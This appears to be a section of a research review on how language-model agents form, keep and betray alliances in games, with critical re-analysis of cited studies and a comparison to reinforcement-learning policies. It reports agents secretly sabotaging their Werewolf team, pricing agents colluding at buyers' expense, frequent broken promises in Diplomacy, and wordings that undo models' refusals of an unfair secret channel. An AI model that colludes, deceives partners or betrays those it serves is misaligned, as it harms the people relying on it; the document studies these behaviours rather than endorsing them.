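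In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed the objective of one member of an existing team. They used Werewolf, a game in which two hidden werewolves play against six villagers. Each night, the werewolves pick a victim. One villager, the seer, can secretly learn another player's role, and another, the doctor, can protect one player from attack. By day, everyone talks and votes to expel someone. The villagers win if they expel both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the remaining villagers.

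The rules therefore set the alliances, and the question is whether a player stays loyal to its own team. Fauchard and colleagues gave one player one of three objectives: help its team win, stay alive whatever happened to the team, or help the other side. They ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

With loyal players, the villagers won about 71% of the time. One villager who cared only about survival reduced this by 13.75 percentage points on average, though the drop was statistically significant in only a few of the combinations. The change was easiest to see in the doctor, who used its protection on itself far more often:

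| Doctor's objective | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the team | 5.7% | 15.3% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Stay alive | 38.0% | 70.3% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Help the other side | 17.1% | 59.7% | 16.2% | 21.0% |

A doctor that wants to survive has an obvious reason to do this, while a saboteur may do it to leave the other villagers unprotected.

The selfish players harmed their team but didn't survive significantly more often. They revealed their role less often, but Fauchard and colleagues suggest that silence can look suspicious in Werewolf. Saboteurs did more damage. A disloyal seer, who knows more than the other players, cut the villagers' win rate by up to 57 points.

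These results mostly show agents following instructions, as with the personas that told agents to be selfish. The players' private reasoning differed clearly between objectives, but their public statements were much harder to tell apart. Loyal seers did disclose their role or what they had learned more often, in 53% of their statements, compared with 37% for selfish seers and 45% for saboteurs. A difference of this size is noticeable over many games but would be little help to villagers trying to spot a traitor in a single game.

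### Instructions for setting prices

Operators are more likely to tell an agent to make money than to betray its team, and small differences in how they word that instruction can affect whether agents collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself.

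The firms face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the demand and cost figures in the experiment, the payoffs in one period work out roughly as follows, for a product that costs 1 to make:

| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Prices above 1.47 therefore suggest that the agents are holding back from undercutting each other, at the buyers' expense. This is collusion, but unlike the alliances in Liar's Bar, it leaves out no third firm, and the buyers are a formula rather than players.

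Both sets of instructions made long-run profit the top priority and told the agents to explore different strategies. One repeated that the agents should not undermine profits. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither suggested colluding. Over 21 runs with each set, both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the instructions that stressed profits, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

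Here, too, one text contained information that the other left out. Fish and colleagues therefore asked the agents given the profit text whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and the agents consistently answered yes. Since they already had this information, it can't have caused the difference, but being reminded of it may have. Zeng and Rudzicz could run the same check by asking models given the neutral offer whether the tool puts other players at a disadvantage.

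The texts differ in several phrases, so we can't tell which one mattered most. But Fish and colleagues found part of the mechanism. Agents with the profit text wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affects prices, the researchers rewound the games to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. The rise was 0.058 with the text that mentioned undercutting and only 0.020 with the profit text, perhaps because agents with the profit text were already careful. These effects are small, and only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so concern about price wars is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

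An instruction against collusion can push prices below the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents told to avoid collusion, without being told how, lowered their prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, which is close to cost. They gave up most of the profit they would have made under ordinary competition.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied how far ahead agents should look. In one game, agents bid for shares of a resource. With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, an agent that bids *x* against a bid of *y* earns 2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. If both bid 0.5, each earns 0.5, and neither can earn more by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

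Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round, mostly copies of Gemini Pro, settled on the competitive bids. Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds changed their bids only slowly, but they reached the low bids when the prompt also explained that everyone would gain by bidding less.

The prompt in this experiment set low bids as the goal, suggested how to signal cooperation, and instructed the agents to punish anyone who exploited them. The result therefore shows that the model can carry out a collusive strategy it has been given. Yao and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as evidence that agents tend to cooperate if they get the opportunity. Fish and colleagues have better evidence that models find a collusive strategy by themselves.

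### System prompts that don't mention the game

Many system prompts contain nothing about points, rivals or profits, but they can still affect how an agent treats others. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Eight models divided $10 under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short (for example, "You are a helpful assistant"), and four were the long prompts of commercial chatbots. The researchers gave each model ten versions of the task, ten times each, to reduce the influence of any one wording.

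The short prompts made little difference to any model except Mixtral. The long prompts for DeepSeek's chatbot and Grok each made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt for Claude had no significant effect. A company that reuses a long chatbot prompt for an agent may therefore unintentionally change how the agent shares money.

The size of the effect is less clear. Most models split the money evenly under most conditions, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Einwiller and colleagues also describe some models inconsistently. They list Llama among those that became more generous, then among those that didn't change significantly with the system prompt. They also list DeepSeek's model among those that shifted, but later say it stayed close to an even split in all settings.

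Claude 3 Haiku was the clearest case of a model whose giving hardly changed with the system prompt, amount or currency. Gemini's giving varied much more, and was far higher when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The game has only one recipient, so it can't show whom an agent would favour among several.

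## Repeatability, invariance and differences between models

A claim that a model's coalition behaviour is stable can mean three things:

- *Repeat consistency*: the model makes the same choice when it gets the identical prompt again.
- *Frame invariance*: the model makes the same choice when the description changes and the payoffs don't.
- *Stable ranking*: several models keep their order, for example from most to least willing to join a secret alliance, when the description changes for all of them.

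Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the unfair version of the secret channel and always accepted the neutral version, so its choices were perfectly repeatable but not at all invariant. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports the same combination in a task unrelated to games, where models picked 20 genes from a list of candidates. Repeating the same prompt gave very stable lists, but for some models two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave lists that hardly overlapped. A researcher who repeated only one prompt would have thought these models were highly reliable.

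A model can also be invariant without being repeatable, if invariance refers to how often it chooses something rather than to each choice. GPT-5.6 Sol was inconsistent about the unfair hint, but its acceptance rate didn't seem to depend on the paraphrase. Whether a model counts as invariant also depends on what is measured. Personas changed Llama-3.1-8B's choices but hardly affected its equilibrium rate.

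The ranking of models can stay the same even when none of them is invariant, for example if a new frame makes every model 20 points more willing to join an alliance. A model's rank can also change when its own behaviour barely does. In Wang and Zhang's vote on who survives, DeepSeek's models shifted less than any other family but went from the largest share of votes for option B to the smallest, because all the others overtook them. If every model were perfectly invariant, the order would stay the same, but models only a point or two apart can swap places after a tiny shift. Rankings also compare averages, so a stable ranking doesn't require any model to repeat its individual choices.

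### Groups that nobody wants to leave

An agent whose choice of partners keeps changing will have difficulty staying in an alliance. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* that whether agents settle into lasting groups depends mainly on how consistent their choices are across repeated trials.

The experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents answered questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and could work alone or in groups. In each round, every agent said whether it would rather stay where it was or move, and one agent moved. The game ended when no agent preferred to move, or after 30 rounds.

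A division into groups is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather join another group or work alone while everyone else stays put. Nash stability concerns moves by one agent at a time, whereas the core accounts for several agents leaving together. Under Nash stability, an agent doesn't need a group's permission to join it.

Some games have no such division. In an example from the paper, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25, but each earns 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent therefore gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving.

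Guo and colleagues compared three ways of asking agents for their preference, with 400 games for each:

| Prompt | Repeat consistency | Games ending in a Nash-stable division |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.64 | 41.8% |
| Request to reason step by step | 0.74 | 58.4% |
| "Coalition-of-Thought" | 0.86 | 73.2% |

Repeat consistency is the probability that an agent states the same preference when asked about the same two groups again. The Coalition-of-Thought prompt has the agent answer a fixed series of questions about the members' abilities, how well these complement each other, the likely results and the effort needed to coordinate, and then state a preference based on expected value per member. When the experimenters assigned groups at random, 28.3% of the divisions were stable.

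A model's repeat consistency also depends on the wording of the question, which raised it from 0.64 to 0.86. The lower figure is surprising because the experimenters set the temperature to 0, where replies should hardly vary. With the Coalition-of-Thought prompt, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered consistency from 0.86 to 0.51 and the share of stable divisions from 73.2% to 41.5%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than good judgement, because an agent that always prefers a bad group can still settle in it. This makes sense, but their data can't separate the two effects. Across the five conditions, consistency and the quality of the agents' preferences (how well they match the computed value of each group) both predict stability almost perfectly, and the two measures have a correlation above 0.99 with each other. The results for single models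 also don't quite follow consistency, since groups made up only of Claude agents were stable more often than GPT-4 groups (81.2% against 78.5%) despite slightly lower consistency (0.89 against 0.91).

### A lower bound and what goes into it

The paper also derives a minimum for the share of stable outcomes. Guo and colleagues estimate that a game involves about 15 decisions, of which five are close enough for an agent to waver. They put consistency at 0.86 for the close decisions and 0.98 for the other ten. If the decisions are independent, the probability that all of them are consistent is

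0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

Even consistent agents may fail to reach a stable division, so the researchers multiply by a third factor of 0.90 and get about 0.35. They take the observed 73.2%, which is well above this, as support for the theory.

The comparison is a weak test because the factor of 0.90 comes from the same games that the bound is supposed to predict. It is the share of games with consistent decisions that ended in a stable division. The theory's own minimum for this factor is 0.38, which would lower the bound to about 0.15, less than random groups achieved.

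Even a bound of 0.38 looks too high. It depends on the assumption that when two groups are worth different amounts to an agent, the difference is at least about 0.08. But according to the published ability scores and payoff formula, the first GPT-4 agent would earn only 0.005 more with one Claude agent than with the other. A gap that small would lower the bound to about 0.01, which almost any result would satisfy.

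### Stable preferences and payoffs

The payoff formula causes a larger problem. A group's value is the average of its members' highest scores in each of the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3, where *k* is the number of members. The members share this value equally.

In the paper's three-agent example, the first agent has scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40, and the second has 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30.

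- Alone, the first agent has an average of 0.46 and a cost of 0.15, so it earns 0.31.
- As a pair, their best scores are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.58. The cost for two is 0.37. That leaves 0.21, or 0.10 each.

Guo and colleagues use this example to show that a pair does better than a group of three, whose members would get 0.02 each. They don't mention that an agent does three times as well alone.

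By the formula, each of the six agents in the experiment would earn at least 0.51 alone, at most 0.20 in any pair, and even less in a larger group. If the agents cared about these payoffs, the only Nash-stable division would be all six working alone. Instead, the average group had 2.1 members.

The 73.2% therefore measures how often agents said they were content where they were, rather than how often leaving would have lost them points. In a reasoning sample from the paper, an agent estimates that its two-member group is worth 0.42, then gives the value per member as 0.14 instead of 0.21. The agents may have had good reasons to prefer being in a group, since members can pool their knowledge, but in that case the formula doesn't describe what they wanted.

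All three models date from 2024. Guo and colleagues expect newer ones to be more consistent and so more stable, but they didn't test any.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison between models. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions, bargaining and public goods games. Most games ran for ten rounds. The prompt had no system message and labelled the options with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, to avoid suggesting cooperation.

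The models were alike in some respects. For example, all of them scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in games where both players gain by making matching choices. But in the ten games that Affonso classes as cooperation games, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is the "48-fold" difference in the paper's headline result.

The two models at the ends of this range faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, copies of themselves and programs with fixed strategies, five times in each combination. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once each. This matters because most of the models respond strongly to their partner's last move. The last column below averages the two columns before it, which gives roughly how often each model would cooperate after the first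 round if its partner cooperated half the time.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | With an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
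| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |

With an even mix, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 points to 12. Opus's partners had cooperated before 72% of its decisions, and Haiku's before 50%. Opus caused some of that difference itself, because strategies such as copying the opponent's last move reward a player that starts by cooperating. Some of it also comes from the choice of opponents.

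The order of the models also changes. GPT-4o Mini ties with Gemini 3 Flash and moves above GPT-4.1. Against partners that always defect, even LLaMA 3.3 70B would cooperate more than Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its partner does, so its place near the bottom is much less likely to change.

Differences between models also depend on the round. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about equally often in the ninth round (55.6% and 54.1%). In the tenth and last round, when nobody could retaliate any more, Opus's rate was 56.9% and Gemini's fell to zero. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the last round, so not all the larger Claude models keep cooperating at the same rate to the end.

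### Developers and generations

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variance in the 25 overall rates. However, three of the seven developers have only one model each, and with so few models, some difference between groups would appear by chance. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% of the variance on average. Rates also vary widely among models from the same developer, from 39.3% to 71.5% for Anthropic and from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI.

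Cooperation also changed a good deal between model generations. It rose in Google's Flash models from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3), but fell in OpenAI's Mini models from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5).

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. Affonso also warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. In the paper's figures, defection slightly less than doubles, from 49.7% to 93.7%. The decline doesn't extend to OpenAI's larger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

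A family name is therefore a poor guide to how the next model will behave. The data cover only one frame, so they can't show whether the ranking of models would change under another. Affonso had planned to test cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts, but didn't run these versions at scale. The order of some models is uncertain even in the neutral frame. The four larger Claude models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, each with a margin of error of six to eight points, so it is unclear which is the most cooperative.

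### Promises in Diplomacy

Few of Affonso's games allow an alliance against a third player. The board game Diplomacy does, and it also lets researchers count broken promises. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that turns the board into text so that ordinary language models can play without special training. The model under test always played France. In the standard set-up, Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six countries.

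To measure betrayal, Duffy and colleagues analysed eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out a promise, and another copy checked whether France's next orders kept it. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To attack together | To support the other's unit |
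|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Gemini has the lowest rate of broken promises in every column, so its rank doesn't depend on which kinds of promises it made. Kimi-K2 has the highest overall rate because of its mix of promises. Nearly half of them (47.9%) were to attack together, a kind that all four models usually broke, while only 5.4% of Mistral-Small's were. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and still broken each kind at its own rate, it would have broken about 55% of them and been the least reliable of the four.

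Duffy and colleagues think the models break the promises that would limit their freedom most, which would show some understanding of strategy. The models may instead break the promises that are harder to carry out. A model can often keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a correct order for a particular unit. They report that models rarely order support, and that the support orders they do write are often invalid. Because a failure to act also counted as a broken promise, some of the betrayals are probably mistakes.

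The judges are another source of error. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o judges agreed with one another 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A judge's output also depends on how its prompt is worded. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues had three small models label tactics such as apologies and compliments in players' messages. The prompt affected the labels' agreement with those of human experts more than the choice of model did. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrasing the judge's prompt changed models' rankings in 43.3% of comparisons when the judge decided whether answers were correct. The rankings were more stable when the judge rated summaries or dialogue.

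### Four prompts for the same board

Duffy and colleagues also wrote three increasingly aggressive versions of the players' prompts, because the models often told their units to hold, which wastes a turn. The last version told players that holding never wins and that their units were conquistadors. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% with the original prompt to 45.8%, 40.8% and finally 24.1%. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, compared with three out of ten before.

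These changes go beyond framing, because the new prompts also gave tactical advice, and they show how strongly the same model's play in Diplomacy depends on its instructions. Duffy and colleagues compared the versions by hold orders, successful orders and wins, but not by betrayal, so nobody knows whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would still be the most reliable partner under the aggressive prompt. It might lose more reliability than the other models, because it made many promises to stay out of the way (41.8% of the total), and a player that has learned never to hold may find these harder to keep.

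A model's opponents can also change its manner. Kimi-K2 wrote aggressive messages to weak opponents and became much more restrained against strong ones.

Outside games, rewording an instruction can change how models rank. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares how well eleven models follow an instruction worded in several ways. Depending on the wording, between 7.4% and 24.1% of the pairs of models swapped places compared with the reference version. In the most disruptive case, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. These percentages don't carry over to coalitions, because joining an alliance is a different kind of task from following an instruction, but they do show that one wording isn't enough to establish a ranking.

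### How much is the model and how much is the frame?

When several models have faced the same set of frames, one can divide the variation in their choices between the two. Four of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted the secret channel at these rates:

| Model | Openly unfair | Neutral | With ethical concerns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
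| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 67.7% |
| Average | 50.0% | 89.5% | 0.75% | 46.75% |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the distance of each of the twelve rates from the overall average of 46.75, square it, and add up the squares. The total is about 27,100.
2. Replace every rate with the average for its model and do the same. This gives about 5,300, or 20% of the total, which is the share that belongs to the model.
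3. Replace every rate with the average for its frame instead. This gives about 15,800, or 58%, which is the share of the frame.
4. The remaining 6,000 or so, or 22%, is the *interaction*, the part that arises because the same frame affects different models differently. Moving from the unfair offer to the neutral one adds 100 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nothing for GPT-4.1.

By this measure, the wording of the offer mattered almost three times as much as the choice of model. But the shares describe only these twelve numbers, not language models in general. Leaving out the version with ethical concerns, which nearly eliminated acceptance in all four models, reverses the result, with the model accounting for 54%, the wording for 22% and their interaction for 25%.

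The choice of models matters just as much. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 responded almost identically to each other across the three frames, so a researcher who studied only these two would attribute practically all the variation to the frame. Models also appear to disagree more about the unfair offer in the table than in the original study, because half of the table's four models refused it, whereas only two of the original twelve did.

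The frame would probably account for a smaller share of the variation if the changes of wording were milder. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B compared 15 countries on various traits. Paraphrasing the question significantly changed a country's position in 8.9% of cases, while changing the setting in which the model was supposedly working did so in 35.6%. The same model answering the same question will therefore tend to look more stable in an experiment that varies the paraphrase than in one that varies the setting.

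A large interaction can leave the ranking of models unchanged. Three of the four models in the table went from 0% or 3% to 100% acceptance depending on the frame, but no model accepted more often than another in one frame and less often in a different one. The ranking is stable mainly because there are so many ties, and it is a poor guide to what any of the models will do. For example, GPT-4.1 is at or near the top in every frame, but it always accepts two of the offers and never accepts the third.

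Zeng and Rudzicz worded their frames to test whether a model's refusal could be undone. To estimate how much the frame matters for agents in real use, researchers would have to draw frames from the prompts that operators write.

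## Comparison with policies trained by reinforcement learning

It is tempting to contrast language models, whose choices shift with the wording, with game-playing programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, whose dispositions seem settled once training ends. Such a program learns from rewards. In *self-play*, its training partners are copies of itself:

1. A neural network starts with random weights, so its first moves are close to random.
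2. Copies of the network take every seat and play the game.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that moves that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
4. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

After that, the weights stay as they are. What remains is a *policy*, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define as a function from a player's observations to the probabilities of its actions:

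π(action | observation)

A language model in a game is also a function with fixed weights:

p(text | context)

Like a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a language model assigns probabilities to actions, because the text it generates contains an action. The training method doesn't neatly separate the two, because most chat models have also had some reinforcement learning, usually based on people's ratings of their answers.

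The clearest difference between these policies and language models is their input. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan and Adak, 2024) lists everything its agents observe: the chips in each pile, the chips each player holds, which players are out, whose turn it is, the phase of the turn and the number of steps so far. With six piles and five chips per player, the paper's formula gives 509 numbers. None of them encodes the name of the game, a character to play or a goal. The designers put the goal into the reward during training, whereas the operator of a language model can write a new goal into the prompt before every game.

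### Learners that don't form alliances

Hughes and colleagues studied alliances in a game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. When no player has chips of their own colour left, the player with the most chips wins one point, and players who tie for first place split it.

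If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie and get a third of a point each. Two players who give each other chips can get half a point each and leave the third with nothing, which is a coalition in the sense used here. But each of the two would do better by accepting chips and giving none back.

Three separate networks learned the game together in ten training runs, each with a different random seed. The researchers measured alliances by how often the agents gave chips away and how they shared the point. The agents soon stopped giving and settled for the three-way tie. When a program that copied the first agent's actions replaced one of the others, the first agent started giving, and the two of them excluded the third player. This result doesn't show whether the first agent had learned to give to that particular player or to anyone who gives back.

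Contracts also produced alliances. In another version, a player could propose a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own, and two matching proposals became binding. Two learners with this option consistently shut out a third that lacked it. When all three had it, they competed to sign contracts with one another. In a weaker version, players could break a contract but lost a point if they did. They still learned to form alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, and the researchers had to make them propose some random contracts during training.

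The same learning method therefore led to alliances or to none, depending on the partners and rules during training. The difficulty also arises in games other than Gifting. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions, and in 54% of them, one stubborn player could put the other two in a similar dilemma.

### So Long Sucker and Diplomacy

John Nash and three colleagues designed So Long Sucker as a four-player game that nobody can win without forming alliances and eventually breaking them. This makes it an attractive test of coalition behaviour, but Sharan and Adak removed negotiation from the game and didn't measure whether any players favoured each other, so their results contain no information about alliances.

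One network learned to play all four seats over 10,000 games. A legal move earned up to five points, with smaller rewards later in the game, and an illegal move lost five. A game of 61 moves, about the average length, would earn roughly 190 points if every move were legal. The three versions of the agent averaged 102 to 108, compared with −9 for random play. These scores mainly measure how well the agents had learned the rules. Players often choose who moves next, so Sharan and Adak could have looked for alliances by counting how often two players chose each other.

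Diplomacy offers a better measure, because a player can order a unit to support another country's attack or defence. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate moves from a collection of more than 150,000 human games. They then trained it further through self-play, with the same network playing all seven countries. It earned rewards for gaining supply centres and for its result at the end of the game. DipNet played the version without messages, in which players can signal to each other only through their orders.

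The researchers counted how many support orders helped another country, and how many of those were *effective*, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them:

| Players | Support orders that helped another country | Share of these that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% |
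| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet helped other countries more often but less usefully. Effective help, the product of the two columns, fell from about 0.75% to 0.48% of all support orders. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the network partly lost its ability to coordinate with others, which fits the failure to cooperate in Gifting. However, a support order that changes nothing may still work as a friendly signal, especially when players can't talk.

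The training method also matters. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) trains agents by repeatedly improving their replies to earlier policies. These agents supported other countries' attacks much more often, and those countries' defences much less often. An agent trained with A2C, the method used for DipNet's self-play, offered both kinds of support less often, but its support succeeded more often. The two papers measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict DipNet's, although it seems to. The 2020 paper measures support as a share of all actions, and it counts support as successful even if the move would have succeeded without it.

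### Different runs and unfamiliar partners

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed don't play well together. This suggests that the game and the learning method don't fully determine alliance behaviour. Their agent, DORA, learned seven-player Diplomacy by self-play, without any human games. The researchers put single agents into games with six copies of another. A player as good as its opponents would score 14.3% on average.

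| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| DORA | SearchBot (based on human games) | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA variant that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA variant that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

In the first two rows, each agent did badly as the outsider, so one run can't simply have produced a stronger player. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different conventions. Two countries attacking a third have to agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and the support fails unless the two orders match. Either arrangement works if everyone expects it, but an agent that expects the other one will be a poor ally.

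This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. The researchers didn't count alliances, and they compared only two runs. An outsider could also do badly because the six copies coordinate better with one another, whatever the outsider does.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that agents trained only by self-play also do badly with people, or with agents that play like people, in the cooperative card game Hanabi. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a sound self-play method leads to a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power.

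Talking to partners may not be enough to make an agent a good ally. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cicero, a Diplomacy program that writes its messages with a language model, won nearly all its games against people but relied less on building alliances than the best human players did.

### Swapping the player numbers

A trained policy can also depend on labels. In the simple game described earlier, three players each name one other player, and two who name each other get 5 points each. If all three choose at random, each of the three possible pairs forms with probability 1/4, so the players earn an average total of 7.5 points. If players 1 and 2 always name each other, the total is 10. Agents that take turns in the three seats earn more with this convention (an average of 3.33 points each, against 2.5), so self-play can easily lead to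 it.

Suppose a policy has learned, as player 1, to name player 2 with 95% probability. Ann is player 2 and Bob is player 3, so the policy nearly always allies with Ann. If Ann and Bob swap numbers and nothing else changes, including the weights and payoffs, the policy still names player 2 as often as before, so it now nearly always allies with Bob.

The player number works like the group labels "Blue" and "Green". A policy that ignored the numbers would have to choose at random between two otherwise identical players. Assigning seats at random during training, as Hughes and colleagues did, stops an agent from relying on always having the same seat, but the group as a whole can still learn that the players in the first two seats should ally.

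The example also shows how agents from two training runs can be incompatible. If the second run has settled on an alliance between players 1 and 3, an agent from the first run that joins as player 1 will name player 2 and miss player 3's offer.

Renaming the game from "Community Game" to "Wall Street Game", however, can't affect this policy, because the name isn't part of its input. The name could affect a policy trained by reinforcement learning if the input included it. An operator could give a language model the same invariance to names by having a program convert every game into one standard text with neutral names.

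Some of these policies also have an input that resembles a persona. DipNet takes the country it is playing as an input, so the same weights can play Austria and Turkey differently. A designer could add an input for a goal or a temperament and train the network to respond to it. Changing that input would then change the agent's behaviour without further training, much as a new system prompt does. However, the designer has to provide for the input in advance, whereas anyone who writes a prompt can invent a new role for a language model.

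The usual contrast is therefore correct that the policy's weights stay fixed and that words it never receives cannot affect it. But the policy will not necessarily keep the same allies or cooperate equally well with every partner.

### Training party negotiators

Further training changes a language model's weights, so it might make the model's behaviour depend less on the prompt. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) tried to create negotiators that keep to their party's positions. They simulated the talks between the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

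The researchers trained a separate Gemma-3 27B model for each party. Each model first learned to imitate answers based on its party's manifesto, then learned from pairs of answers to prefer the party's position to a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, the models also received relevant passages from their parties' manifestos. They negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 policy areas, and the model for N-VA, the largest party, drafted the agreements.

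Van Mulders and colleagues used another language model to trace each provision in the final agreements to its origin. A party earned three points for a provision that survived intact, two for a provision that was weakened, and one for contributing to a compromise. In all three simulations, N-VA had the most influence (40.0% on average), followed by CD&V (31.8%) and Open Vld (28.2%).

The stable order is evidence of consistency between repeated runs, but it doesn't show that training made the agents resistant to changes in the prompt, because the researchers never changed the prompts. They also left to future work any comparison with untrained models or with models given their party role only through a prompt. N-VA had other advantages that could explain its lead, since it wrote the drafts and its model was told how much voting power each party had.

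The design relies on the prompt to change the agents' behaviour. The model trained to argue for N-VA also had to draft the agreement as a neutral broker, and the switch between roles depended only on its instructions. The manifesto passages in the prompt could also explain much of the agents' loyalty to their parties. Even so, 28.9% of the classified provisions had no basis in any manifesto.

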